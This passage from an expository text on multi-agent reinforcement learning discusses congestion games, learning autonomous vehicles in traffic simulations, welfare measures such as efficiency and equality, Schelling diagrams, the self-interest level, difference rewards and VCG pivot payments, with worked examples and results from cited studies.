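| Number of controllers | Drivers on the narrow road | Total travel time (minutes) | Ratio to the best total |
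|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 750 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 667 | 778 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 750 | 813 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 909 | 917 | 1.22 |
| Very many | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.33 |

The pattern matches the toy orchard, where each agent bore 1/*n* of the damage. Two or three controllers lose little, but many controllers behave almost like individual drivers.

Roman and Turrini tested the theory on Braess's network with one, two or three learning controllers. The controllers used A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of how well the policy performs. Over 100 rounds, the lowest possible total was 150 and the worst was 200. The theory predicts totals of 150 for one controller, 156 for two equal controllers and 163 for three. The learned totals, averaged over three runs, came close to these predictions.

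They also claim that their formula bounds the loss on every network. This is doubtful, because the formula's bound never exceeds 4/3 for linear delays, but the known worst case is 3/2 when large players can divide their traffic among routes. The problem doesn't affect the figures for Pigou's roads.

Competition for customers can increase total travel time. Suppose one controller has 200 drivers and another has 800. The small one sends all its drivers down the narrow road, while the large one sends 400 down each road to reduce its own customers' average travel time. The small controller's customers then take 0.6 minutes and the large one's take 0.8 on average, so customers have a reason to leave the large controller even though it is the one limiting traffic on the narrow road. Roman and Turrini conclude that customers will keep moving until the controllers are equal in size, which is when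 total travel time is highest.

A service can also fail its users by gathering too little information about routes. In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, Li and Duan (2024) model an app that always recommends the route that currently looks shortest, as they say Google Maps and Waze do. A driver who tries an uncertain route risks a slow trip, while later drivers benefit from the report, so selfish users try such routes too rarely. In the model, total cost can be more than twice the minimum. Hiding all information from one group of users and giving the rest randomised recommendations keeps total cost below 5/4 of the minimum without payments.

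### Learning vehicles among human drivers

Two groups of simulations published in 2025 replaced some human drivers with autonomous vehicles that learn which routes to take. Both used SUMO, which simulates each vehicle's movement, and treated every training episode as one day's commute.

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) studies a very simple case with 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way where the routes meet. This creates two equilibria, one in which everyone takes the shorter route and trips average 53.1 seconds, and one in which everyone takes the longer route and trips average 65.9 seconds. A single learning vehicle among 21 human drivers quickly learned to take the same route as the others.

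Psarou and colleagues then replaced ten drivers and tried seven learning algorithms. The table gives average travel times in seconds for four of them, with the human drivers' routes fixed:

| | From 53.1 s: vehicles | From 53.1 s: humans | From 53.1 s: all | From 65.9 s: vehicles | From 65.9 s: humans | From 65.9 s: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent PPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 69.9 | 62.6 | 65.9 |
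| Independent PPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 69.9 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 61.1 | 69.7 |
| Independent soft actor-critic | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 82.0 | 61.0 | 70.6 |

Multi-agent PPO trains the agents with shared information, and soft actor-critic rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. Only the two PPO methods learned to follow the crowd, which took them hundreds or thousands of simulated days. The other five methods still chose almost at random after 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

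Who lost depended on the starting point. When traffic began at the faster equilibrium, the failed algorithms cost both groups more than ten seconds. From the slower equilibrium, the vehicles lost about ten seconds under Q-learning, while the humans gained about one and a half. (The humans' gain may look larger, but the twelve remaining drivers were already faster than average. When PPO reproduced the slower equilibrium exactly, they averaged 62.5 seconds, not 65.9.)

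The result for PPO also changed when the humans could change routes. In runs that began at the faster equilibrium, traffic drifted towards the slower route. With multi-agent PPO, the humans averaged 78.0 seconds and the vehicles 65.6.

Unlike the losses on Pigou's roads, these came from bad learning rather than a conflict of interest, because a vehicle that left the faster equilibrium harmed itself as well as the others. The experiment shows that unreliable learners can disrupt a system even when its incentives are sound.

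Incentives had more influence in the larger simulation. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers on the street network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with each driver choosing among three routes. After 1,000 days, autonomous vehicles replaced 377 of the drivers. Each vehicle learned separately by deep Q-learning, first for 3,000 days with the humans' habits fixed and then for 2,000 days in which the humans could adapt too.

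The researchers gave the vehicles six different rewards, in three runs each. Positive figures mean shorter trips than before the vehicles arrived:

| What each vehicle tried to do | Vehicles | Humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Shorten its own trip and those of other vehicles | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
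| Shorten its own trip and lengthen the humans' | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Shorten everyone's trips (altruistic) | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Lengthen the humans' trips (malicious) | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

Selfish vehicles gained by filling the best routes, and some humans moved to worse ones. The humans lost an average of a little over a second on a three-minute trip, though the loss varied a good deal between parts of the town. Traffic overall improved slightly. This is consistent with Pigou, because the simulated humans choose partly at random and did not start at an equilibrium.

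The altruistic vehicles did badly even on the measure they were rewarded for, the average travel time of everyone on the road around the same time. One vehicle's choice of route barely affects that average, so the vehicles probably could not learn which of their choices had helped. A reward that includes the harm to others is not enough if the agent cannot learn from it.

The advantage of autonomous vehicles over human drivers may also shrink as their share of traffic grows. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, simulated Manhattan traffic with 12.5 and then 20 percent of the human drivers replaced by autonomous vehicles. The autonomous vehicles arrived sooner than the humans in both cases, but their advantage was smaller at 20 percent.

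### Faster and slower learners

Agents that are selfish in the same way may still learn at different speeds. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) use the learning rate to represent unequal access to time and information. They simulated 200 Q-learning commuters, half from each of two starting points, for 10,000 rounds and repeated each experiment 40 times.

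The first network was a version of Braess's with two starting points. Opening the shortcut raises total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, and the learners' total cost ended up between those values. Neither group had a lasting advantage when both learned at the same rate, but when one learned up to five times as fast, the slower learners had longer trips, and the gap remained at the end of training. Total cost was about the same in both cases, so it would not have revealed the gap on its own.

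Michailidis and colleagues then modelled the Amsterdam metro, with passengers travelling to the central station from the west and the east. The cost of a journey is its scheduled time, increased for crowding. They compared the network before 2018, the present one with the North–South line, and a possible future one with a new connection from the west. The equilibrium figures improve at each stage:

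| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | Gap in average cost between west and east |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.8 |
| With the possible new connection | 6,648 | 4.5 |

The price of anarchy is 1 in all three networks, so selfish choice does not raise the total cost once everyone has adapted. The learners took a long time to reach equilibrium, especially when one group learned much faster than the other. In the present network, western passengers remained worse off than they would be at equilibrium if eastern passengers learned faster. With the possible new connection, some combinations of learning rates never reached the lowest total cost.

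Slow learners can also gain, as one did in a population of fast learners in Carissimo and colleagues' experiment. They changed one agent out of 100 and kept exploration constant, while Michailidis and colleagues changed half the population and gradually phased out exploration. Which kind of learner gains seems to depend on what the other agents are doing.

### Evidence from real roads

None of these experiments put learning vehicles on a real road. Psarou and colleagues explain why even a good simulator is a poor substitute. Simulators model ordinary traffic flow well but not accidents. The simulated commuters leave at the same time every day, while real ones change their plans or stay at home. Researchers also lack an accurate model of how people choose routes and respond to new kinds of traffic. And a real network can offer as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible routes, compared with two or three in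 the simulations. Training the vehicles in a real city would avoid these gaps, but their mistakes would harm other drivers.

The simulations show that certain failures can happen under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions occur, so the losses of 0.7 percent or ten seconds are not forecasts for any city.

These studies also offer little field evidence for the underlying theory. Michailidis and colleagues write that others have observed Braess's paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul, but present no traffic measurements from those cities. Such cases are hard to interpret, since travel times may fall after a road closes because some people take the train, travel at another hour or stay at home. Demonstrating the paradox would require showing that the same trips became faster.

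In the metro model, western passengers switch to Amsterdam's North–South line at equilibrium. Michailidis and colleagues report that the real line became the busiest in the network after it opened, which gives some support to the model's account of how people choose routes. Testing the claim about slow learners would require records of how quickly different groups of passengers changed their journeys and how long those journeys took in the meantime.

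## Measuring the loss to the group

In Pigou's two-road example, we can calculate the lowest possible total travel time, and the price of anarchy is the ratio of the actual total to that minimum. No comparable formula gives the best harvest in the simulated orchard, so researchers must estimate the group's loss from what they can observe while the agents learn.

Reinforcement learning studies usually track one agent's return over training. With several agents, that curve can hide a collapse because the return depends on both the agent's skill and the state of the resource. Suppose twelve agents collect 50 apples each, for a total of 600. Later the total falls to 300, but one agent has become much faster than the rest and still collects 50. Its curve is flat, although the other eleven now average only about 23. If that agent improved a little more, its curve would rise while the group's harvest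 shrank.

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track how a group with mixed incentives is doing. They introduced four measures that later work has widely reused.

### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Suppose *N* agents play an episode of *T* steps. Agent *i* receives the reward *r*ₜⁱ at step *t*, and *R*ⁱ is the plain sum of its rewards, without discounting. The four measures are

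$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i\right] \text{ with } t_i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

Efficiency, *U*, is the group's total reward per step. Equality, *E*, is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Sustainability, *S*, is the average time at which agents collect rewards. Peace, *P*, is the average number of agents not in time-out.

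In a hypothetical episode of 100 steps, four agents collect 40, 30, 20 and 10 apples. Efficiency is 100/100, or 1 apple per step. The six pairs of agents differ by 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30 apples, which add up to 100. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 200, and equality is 1 − 200/(2 × 4 × 100) = 0.75.

In a second episode, the agents strip the orchard early and collect 8 apples each. Efficiency drops to 0.32, but equality rises to 1, its maximum. Every agent is worse off, including the one that had collected least, so a high equality score is not evidence that a commons is healthy.

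The choice is harder if the second group collects 20 apples each. Efficiency is then 0.8, lower than in the first episode, but the poorest agent has twice as much. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of the agents' returns, from egalitarian welfare, the smallest return. The first group has higher utilitarian welfare, but the second has higher egalitarian welfare. No experiment can settle which measure to use. The question arises only with several agents, because the two measures are identical for a single agent.

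The equality formula also works only when no agent's return is negative. If two agents end with 10 and −8, it gives a meaningless −3.5. Returns can be negative in versions of the game where agents fine one another, such as those in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018).

Rewards must also be comparable between agents. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. Comparing the sentences directly makes the betrayer look like the victim. Demir and colleagues instead place each agent's reward on a scale from 0 for its own worst result to 1 for its best, so the betrayer scores 1 and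 the partner 0.

Rescaling also removes real differences between the players. When both prisoners stay silent, one serves one year and the other six, yet both score 0.67. The rescaled figures are therefore a poor measure of who is badly off, though they are good for judging who cooperated.

Agents that harvest evenly through a 1,000-step episode score about 500 on sustainability, and agents that strip the orchard in the first 200 steps score about 100. But the measure doesn't depend on how many apples an agent collects, so an agent that finds a single apple at step 900 scores 900. Agents that wait until step 800 and then take everything also score about 900.

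Despite these faults, sustainability was the earliest warning sign in Perolat and colleagues' experiment. It fell steadily during the first 900 episodes, before the harvest collapsed, because agents were collecting apples earlier and earlier.

Peace must be interpreted with the most care. With twelve agents and a 25-step time-out, 40 beam hits in a 1,000-step episode remove 1,000 agent-steps and lower peace from 12 to 11. Demir and colleagues describe peace as a measure of how much policies defect. In the orchard, however, the time-outs helped the trees recover, so peace fell as the harvest improved. Agents in this game also conflict by using the beam, so a game without one would need a different measure.

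### Reading a Schelling diagram

The four measures describe an outcome but not the choice that each agent faced. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows that choice when every agent follows one of two policies, usually labelled cooperation and defection. Let *R*_c(*k*) and *R*_d(*k*) be the average returns of cooperators and defectors when *k* agents cooperate. Hughes and colleagues define the diagram as a plot of *R*_c(*ℓ* + 1) and *R*_d(*ℓ*) against *ℓ*, the number of other agents that cooperate, where the extra 1 counts the agent itself when it cooperates.

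For the toy orchard with five agents and damage of 4.5 per extra unit taken, the two curves pass through these points:

| Others who hold back | Return if the agent holds back | Return if it takes the extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.6 | −3.5 |
| 1 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 |

The gap between the curves is the agent's private incentive, here always 0.1 in favour of taking. The slope is the externality. Each time one more of the others holds back, the agent gains 0.9, whichever policy it follows itself. One agent's restraint is thus worth 0.9 to each of the other four, or 3.6 in total, which is the social cost of taking the extra unit. In general, when *ℓ* others cooperate, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection costs them

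$$\ell\left[R_c(\ell+1) - R_c(\ell)\right] + (N-1-\ell)\left[R_d(\ell+1) - R_d(\ell)\right]$$

The table also shows how many agents must hold back together for holding back to benefit them. An agent that holds back alone gets −3.6, which is worse than the −3.5 each agent gets when all five take the extra unit. If two hold back, they get −2.7 each, so the minimum viable coalition has two members. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that a dilemma generally takes more coordination to resolve when its minimum viable coalition is larger.

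In some games, a player does better by cooperating once enough others cooperate. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) plots the diagram for a six-player version of the stag hunt in which each player either paddles or flails. When three of the other five paddle, a player earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing.

Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams at two points in training to compare two policies, using the beam and abstaining from it. After 3,000 episodes, the curve for beam users was above the curve for abstainers everywhere, so all twelve agents would use the beam at equilibrium. However, the average return was highest with seven abstainers.

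The slopes of the two curves explain why the group did not do best when everyone abstained. After 500 episodes, both curves sloped downwards, so an agent that gave up the beam harmed all the others. By episode 3,000, once more than five agents abstained, each additional abstainer raised the returns of the remaining beam users but lowered those of the other abstainers. This was probably because the beam users faced fewer rivals using the beam, while the abstainers had to share the apples with more agents that were not in time-out. Calling the abstainers "cooperators" would therefore be misleading.

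A Schelling diagram needs two fixed policies, and in a video game the researcher has to construct them. Leibo and colleagues point out that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so they choose a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation and those above the higher one as defection, which leaves out everything in between. Hughes and colleagues change the environment instead. They stop some agents from picking apples where few are left, and in Clean Up they remove some agents' ability to clean.

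The kind of dilemma a game appears to be can depend on which policies are compared. Willis and colleagues found that agents in Commons Harvest did better by defecting, however many others cooperated, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. In the open orchard of *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found that an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did, and gained from defecting only once some of them defected, which resembles a stag hunt. The orchards had different layouts, and the cooperators were trained with a fully shared reward in *SocialJax* but a partly shared one in Willis and colleagues' experiment. Neither diagram rules out a third policy that would do better than the two plotted.

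### The self-interest level

A Schelling diagram shows that defection pays. The self-interest level measures how much the rewards would have to change before it stopped paying. Suppose each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent *i* then receives

$$R'_i = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

With *s* = 1 the agents are selfish. With *s* = 1/*n* they all receive the group's average, which is a team reward. The self-interest level *s*\* is the largest share that still makes cooperation every agent's better choice, whichever of the two policies the others follow:

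$$s^* = \max\left\{s \;\middle|\; R'_i(\pi_c, \pi_{-i}) > R'_i(\pi_d, \pi_{-i}) \text{ for all } i \text{ and } \pi_{-i}\right\}$$

Here π_c is a cooperative policy and π_d a defecting one. (Strictly, *s*\* is the limit that such shares approach, since at the limit itself the two choices are equally good.)

In the toy orchard, taking an extra unit changes the taker's own return by 1 − *c*/*n* and everyone else's by −*c*/*n*. After sharing, the taker's gain is

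$$s\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right) - \frac{1-s}{n-1}\,(n-1)\,\frac{c}{n} = s - \frac{c}{n}$$

An agent holds back when *s*, the share of its reward it keeps, is below *c*/*n*, where *n* is the size of the group. Sharing reduces the agent's gain but leaves the damage term unchanged, because everyone loses the same amount anyway. With *c* = 4.5, agents can keep up to 90 percent of their reward and still hold back in a group of five, but only up to 4.5 percent in a group of 100. For the 100 commuters, the same calculation gives a gain from driving of 9*s* − 1, so they walk if they keep less than a ninth of their reward.

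Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculated how much of its own reward each player can keep before defecting becomes the better choice in simple games. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. If each player keeps a share *s* of its reward and transfers the rest to the other, defecting is worth *s* to a player and cooperating is worth 3(1 − *s*). The two are equal at *s* = 3/4. With three players in a circle, each able to help only the next, the level falls to 3/5 if players split their transfers equally, because half of each transfer goes to someone who has no influence on the giver's reward. It returns to 3/4 if each player sends its whole transfer to the one whose choice affects it.

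These calculations need rewards in a common unit that all players value equally. They also depend on how welfare is measured. Willis and colleagues note that their prisoner's dilemma stops being a social dilemma if welfare means the smallest reward any player gets. When both players defect, each gets 1. If one switches to cooperation, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4, so the total rises but the minimum falls.

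The self-interest level measures how strong the temptation to defect is, whereas the price of anarchy measures how much the group loses when agents give in to it. The temptation can be weak even when the loss is large. In the five-agent orchard with *c* = 4.5, the group loses 3.5 for each extra unit taken, but agents can keep 90 percent of their reward and still hold back. With *c* = 1.1, the group loses only 0.1 per unit, yet agents must give up more than three quarters of their reward before they hold back. A low self-interest level therefore indicates that cooperation will be hard to get, but it does not measure how much the group could lose.

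### Estimating the level by experiment

A full Markov game has too many policies to list, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. In all three games they used PPO and the same curriculum as in the orchard, adding selfish agents one at a time and then lowering the share each one kept. They trained the agents for 9,000 episodes at each share. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder than starting with cooperative ones, because the agents have to abandon a bad equilibrium.

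In principle, the estimate is the largest share at which the group does as well as it would with a team reward. In practice, Willis and colleagues compared each share with whichever one had the highest average. They used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference, and rejected a share if its *p*-value was below 0.1. The table gives the average total reward over five runs near the threshold:

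| Share kept | Commons Harvest | *p* | Clean Up | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 0.01 | | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 540 | best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | best |
| 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | | | 4,313 | 0.17 |

The estimates are between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At a share of 0.29 among seven agents, each agent weights its own apples two and a half times as heavily as another agent's. Externality Mushrooms has no comparable threshold, because sharing never improved the total. In its Schelling diagram, total welfare was highest when one player defected, so the game fails Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma.

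The estimate for Clean Up depends on the cut-off. With the more usual 0.05, a share of 0.29 would have passed and the estimate would have matched the one for Commons Harvest. Five runs is also a small sample, which pushes the estimate upwards because a share passes unless the test shows it is worse. The large difference between 295 and 540 in Commons Harvest is more convincing than the exact boundary in either game.

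Guo and colleagues did not formally estimate the level of sharing needed, but their results give a rough check. They varied how much another agent's reward counted relative to an agent's own. Agents in Clean Up did best at a ratio of one half, the same as in Willis and colleagues' experiment. The open orchard seemed to need much more sharing. Agents there collected 283 apples at one half, 393 at three quarters and 420 with a team reward, whereas the ratio at Willis and colleagues' threshold was only 0.4. Part of the disagreement comes from the standard for success, since Guo and colleagues required 95 percent of the best return and 393 is about 94 percent of 420.

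Sharing also makes equality harder to measure. In one of Willis and colleagues' Clean Up runs, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others picked. If the other six had picked 100 apples each, equality would be 0.86 before sharing and 0.98 after it with a share of 0.25. A published equality score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it was calculated from rewards before or after sharing.

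### Bad incentives or poor learning

Low efficiency can come from bad incentives or from poor learning, as in the orchard, and the score alone cannot separate the two.

One way to measure the loss is to train the agents with a team reward, which removes the conflict of interest. Any remaining shortfall should come from poor learning or poor coordination. But the best possible result is usually unknown, so researchers often treat the team-reward result as the optimum. In Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, selfish agents collected nothing and agents with a team reward collected 970, but agents that shared only part of their reward collected 1,780. Taking 970 as the optimum would have missed almost half of the loss.

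*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) found the same problem in a simulated market. With more than two companies and two investors, PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards settled on poor policies. Another learning method, Advantage Alignment, kept welfare high in the same market, so better results were possible. The paper tentatively suggests that it becomes harder to detect the effect of each agent's actions as the group grows. The orchard is an even simpler counterexample, since seven agents with shared rewards collected less than one agent working alone.

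The group's result can also change when the incentives have not. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, all using one neural network, and each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more during training, although the payoffs stayed the same. Dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently reduced the collapse in cooperation. The payoffs still favoured defection, so incentives may have contributed, but the experiment shows that a fall in cooperation is not enough to prove that incentives have become worse.

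Measuring knowledge separately from reward also helps avoid the opposite error of blaming ignorance for everything. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of language-model agents play orchard and river games with hidden rules, and recorded how many rules the agents discovered. Each team had five trials on the same map. Discovering rules often improved results, but every team still eventually exhausted the orchard. A single cooperative agent in a group of different models could not prevent this. Ignorance of the rules was therefore not the whole problem, though an agent may know how apples grow and still plan badly.

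The most direct test is to hold the other agents' policies fixed and train a new agent against them. If the new agent finds a policy that earns more, the group was not at an equilibrium, and poor learning explains at least part of the result. This would happen with the agents that ate red mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms. If the new agent finds nothing better, bad incentives become a more likely explanation, but the new agent may also have learned poorly. Changing only the rewards, as Willis and colleagues did in Commons Harvest, gives better evidence.

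### Harm outside the measures

These measures, like the formula for social cost, leave out anyone who has no reward in the game, such as the schoolchildren beside the commuters' road. A group of fishers could share all their profits, score perfectly on efficiency and equality, and still pollute someone else's beach.

Efficiency also leaves out harm after the episode ends. The orchard resets after each episode, so apples left on the trees add nothing to the measure, and a group that maximises efficiency should strip them in the last few steps. Measuring the stock directly helps. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map, but they warn that the count can also be high because overly altruistic agents leave apples for one another and collect few or none, so the stock has to be read together with the harvest.

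Finally, knowing the group's loss is not enough to tell who caused it. In the made-up episode with returns of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the agent with 40 apples may have stripped other agents' patches or looked after the only patch that survived. The full-time cleaner in Clean Up picked no apples, yet the other six agents depended on its work.

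## Measuring the harm done by one agent

Suppose one agent collects 40 apples and the other three collect 60 in total. Whether the first agent harmed the others depends on how many apples they would have collected without it. If they would have collected 80, it reduced their total by 20; if they would have collected 45, it raised their total by 15. Most measures of one agent's harm use this comparison, but they differ in what replaces the agent and in whether the other agents are allowed to respond to the change.

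### The difference reward

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer turned this comparison into a training reward in the late 1990s. Let *G* be total welfare, *a*ᵢ the action of agent *i*, *a*₋ᵢ the actions of the others and *c*ᵢ a fixed default action. The difference reward of agent *i* is

$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

When walking is the default, a commuter who walks gets 0, and one who drives gets −91, their own gain minus the social cost of the trip.

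The second term does not contain *a*ᵢ. If agent *i* switches to another action *a*′ᵢ while the others keep theirs, that term stays the same and cancels:

$$D_i(a'_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a'_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

When an agent's move raises its difference reward, it raises total welfare, *G*, by the same amount. As *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out, this holds whatever is subtracted from *G*, as long as the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own move.

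The guarantee covers one agent changing at a time, so it does not solve coordination problems. In the stag hunt, two hare hunters earn a total of 4, and the total drops to 3 if one of them hunts the stag alone, so neither has a reason to switch, even with a difference reward.

A team reward also rises exactly when total welfare does, but it is harder to learn from. If each of the other 99 commuters drives on a random half of all days, daily total welfare has a standard deviation of about 450 units. One commuter's choice changes total welfare by 91 units, and a learner with a team reward has to detect that effect amid the much larger variation. The difference reward is −91 for driving and 0 for walking every day, because the effect of the other commuters cancels.

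*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early study by Wolpert and Tumer, compared three rewards for agents that each week chose one of seven nights to attend. The rewards were the total value of all seven nights, an equal share of the chosen night's value, and a difference reward, which is the total minus what it would be without the agent. Suppose a night is worth 12 with four people and 10 with five. The fifth person's equal share is 2, which makes the crowded night look attractive, but the difference reward is 10 − 12 = −2. The difference reward also requires figures for only that night, whereas the total requires them for all seven. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes a similar problem in computer networks, where a team reward requires sending every router the throughput of the whole network at each step.

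*G*(*c*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) is hard to measure because it depends on a joint action that the agents never took. In a simulator, one can rerun the step with the default action, but elsewhere one has to estimate the result. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes some methods in which each agent learns an approximation of the reward function, and others that use a central critic, a network that estimates the return of any joint action.

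The default action also needs choosing. One option, which Wolpert and Tumer named the aristocrat utility, is to subtract the average result of the agent's own policy instead of the result of one fixed action. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, which also works when actions are continuous quantities such as speed. The table shows a commuter's difference reward under four choices, when 50 of the other commuters drive:

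| Compared with | If the commuter drives | If the commuter walks |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | −91 | 0 |
| Driving | 0 | 91 |
| Tossing a coin between the two | −45.5 | 45.5 |
| Not existing | −140 | −49 |

The figures in the last row are so low because they include the dirty air that the commuter breathes. Walking is 91 ahead in every row, so the choice of row hardly affects training, but it greatly affects how we judge harm, as it did with the warehouse robots.

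*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups, compares each agent with a replacement that acts at random. Seven of the ten agents in its four test environments had negative scores, meaning random replacements would have done better. The paper also converts the scores into percentages that ignore the sign, so in a predator–prey game, an agent with a score of −8.3 has 71 percent of the "contribution" and its partner, with +3.3, has 29 percent.

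### The pivot payment

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what every agent gains and loses. Often only the agents know this, and they may exaggerate. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports of their gains and losses into a decision and a set of payments. It sets the payments so that reporting honestly is in each agent's interest.

Each agent *i* reports a value *v*ᵢ(*a*) for every possible outcome *a*. The mechanism picks the outcome *a*\* with the highest sum of reported values and charges each agent its pivot payment, which is what the others would have had without its claims minus what they have with them:

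$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

Suppose three agents value a single item at 10, 7 and 4, and all bid honestly in an auction for it. The first agent wins. Without it, the second agent would have received the item, so the winner pays 7, the value the others lose because it takes part. The losers pay nothing because removing either of them changes nothing for the rest. This is Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

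Lying does not help in this auction. The winner gains 3 and would still gain 3 if it bid 8 or 50, because the price depends only on the other bids. If it bid below 7, it would lose the item. If the second agent bid 11 to win, it would pay 10 for something worth 7 to it.

The general argument takes one line. After paying, agent *i* has

$$v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*) - \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b)$$

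The last term does not depend on agent *i*'s report, so the agent does best when the mechanism picks the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, which are the others' reported values and its own true value. If the agent reports its true value, the mechanism picks that outcome, whatever the others report.

Like the difference reward, this expression is total welfare minus a term that the agent cannot influence. But the difference reward keeps the other agents' actions fixed, while the pivot payment assumes that without agent *i*'s claims they would get the best outcome available to them.

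### Charges in a Markov game

Unlike in a single auction, the current joint action in a Markov game affects what everyone can get later and what they will have to pay for it. Ng and colleagues therefore run the mechanism at every time step. Each agent influences events only by submitting a value for every joint action, and the mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total. Each agent then receives its reward from the environment and makes its pivot payment for that step.

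To value a joint action properly, an agent has to look ahead. Let *h* be the history so far, *h*′ the history one step later, *a*′ the joint action that the mechanism will pick then and *p*′ᵢ what agent *i* will pay then. Ng and colleagues define

$$q_{t,i}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t,i} + q_{t+1,i}(h', a')\right]$$

$$c_{t,i}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[p'_i + c_{t+1,i}(h', a')\right]$$

$$v_{t,i}(h, a) = q_{t,i}(h, a) - c_{t,i}(h, a)$$

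Here *q* is the reward the agent expects up to its horizon, *c* is the total it expects to pay from the next step onwards, and *v* = *q* − *c* is the value it submits. Both *q* and *c* are zero beyond the horizon, so one can compute them by working backwards from there.

The agent doesn't deduct the current step's charge from the values it submits, because the mechanism calculates the charge from those values. Deducting it can lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier example, two agents value a treasure at 100 and 90. If the first expects to pay 90 and so submits only 10, while the second submits 90, the second gets the treasure for a charge of 10.

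The two-step factory example illustrates the definitions. Agents 1, 2 and 3 value a unit at 100, 80 and 60 respectively, and agent 3 arrives only for the second step.

At the second step there is no future left, so the mechanism runs an ordinary auction among the agents that still want a unit. If agent 1 took the first unit, agent 2 wins the second and pays 60, because agent 3 goes without. If agent 2 took the first unit, agent 1 wins the second and also pays 60. If the mechanism wasted the first unit on agent 3, who was not there to use it, agent 1 would win the second and pay 80. The values at the first step follow from these results:

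| First unit goes to | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Agent 3's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Agent 2 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 80 − 0 = 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Agent 3 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

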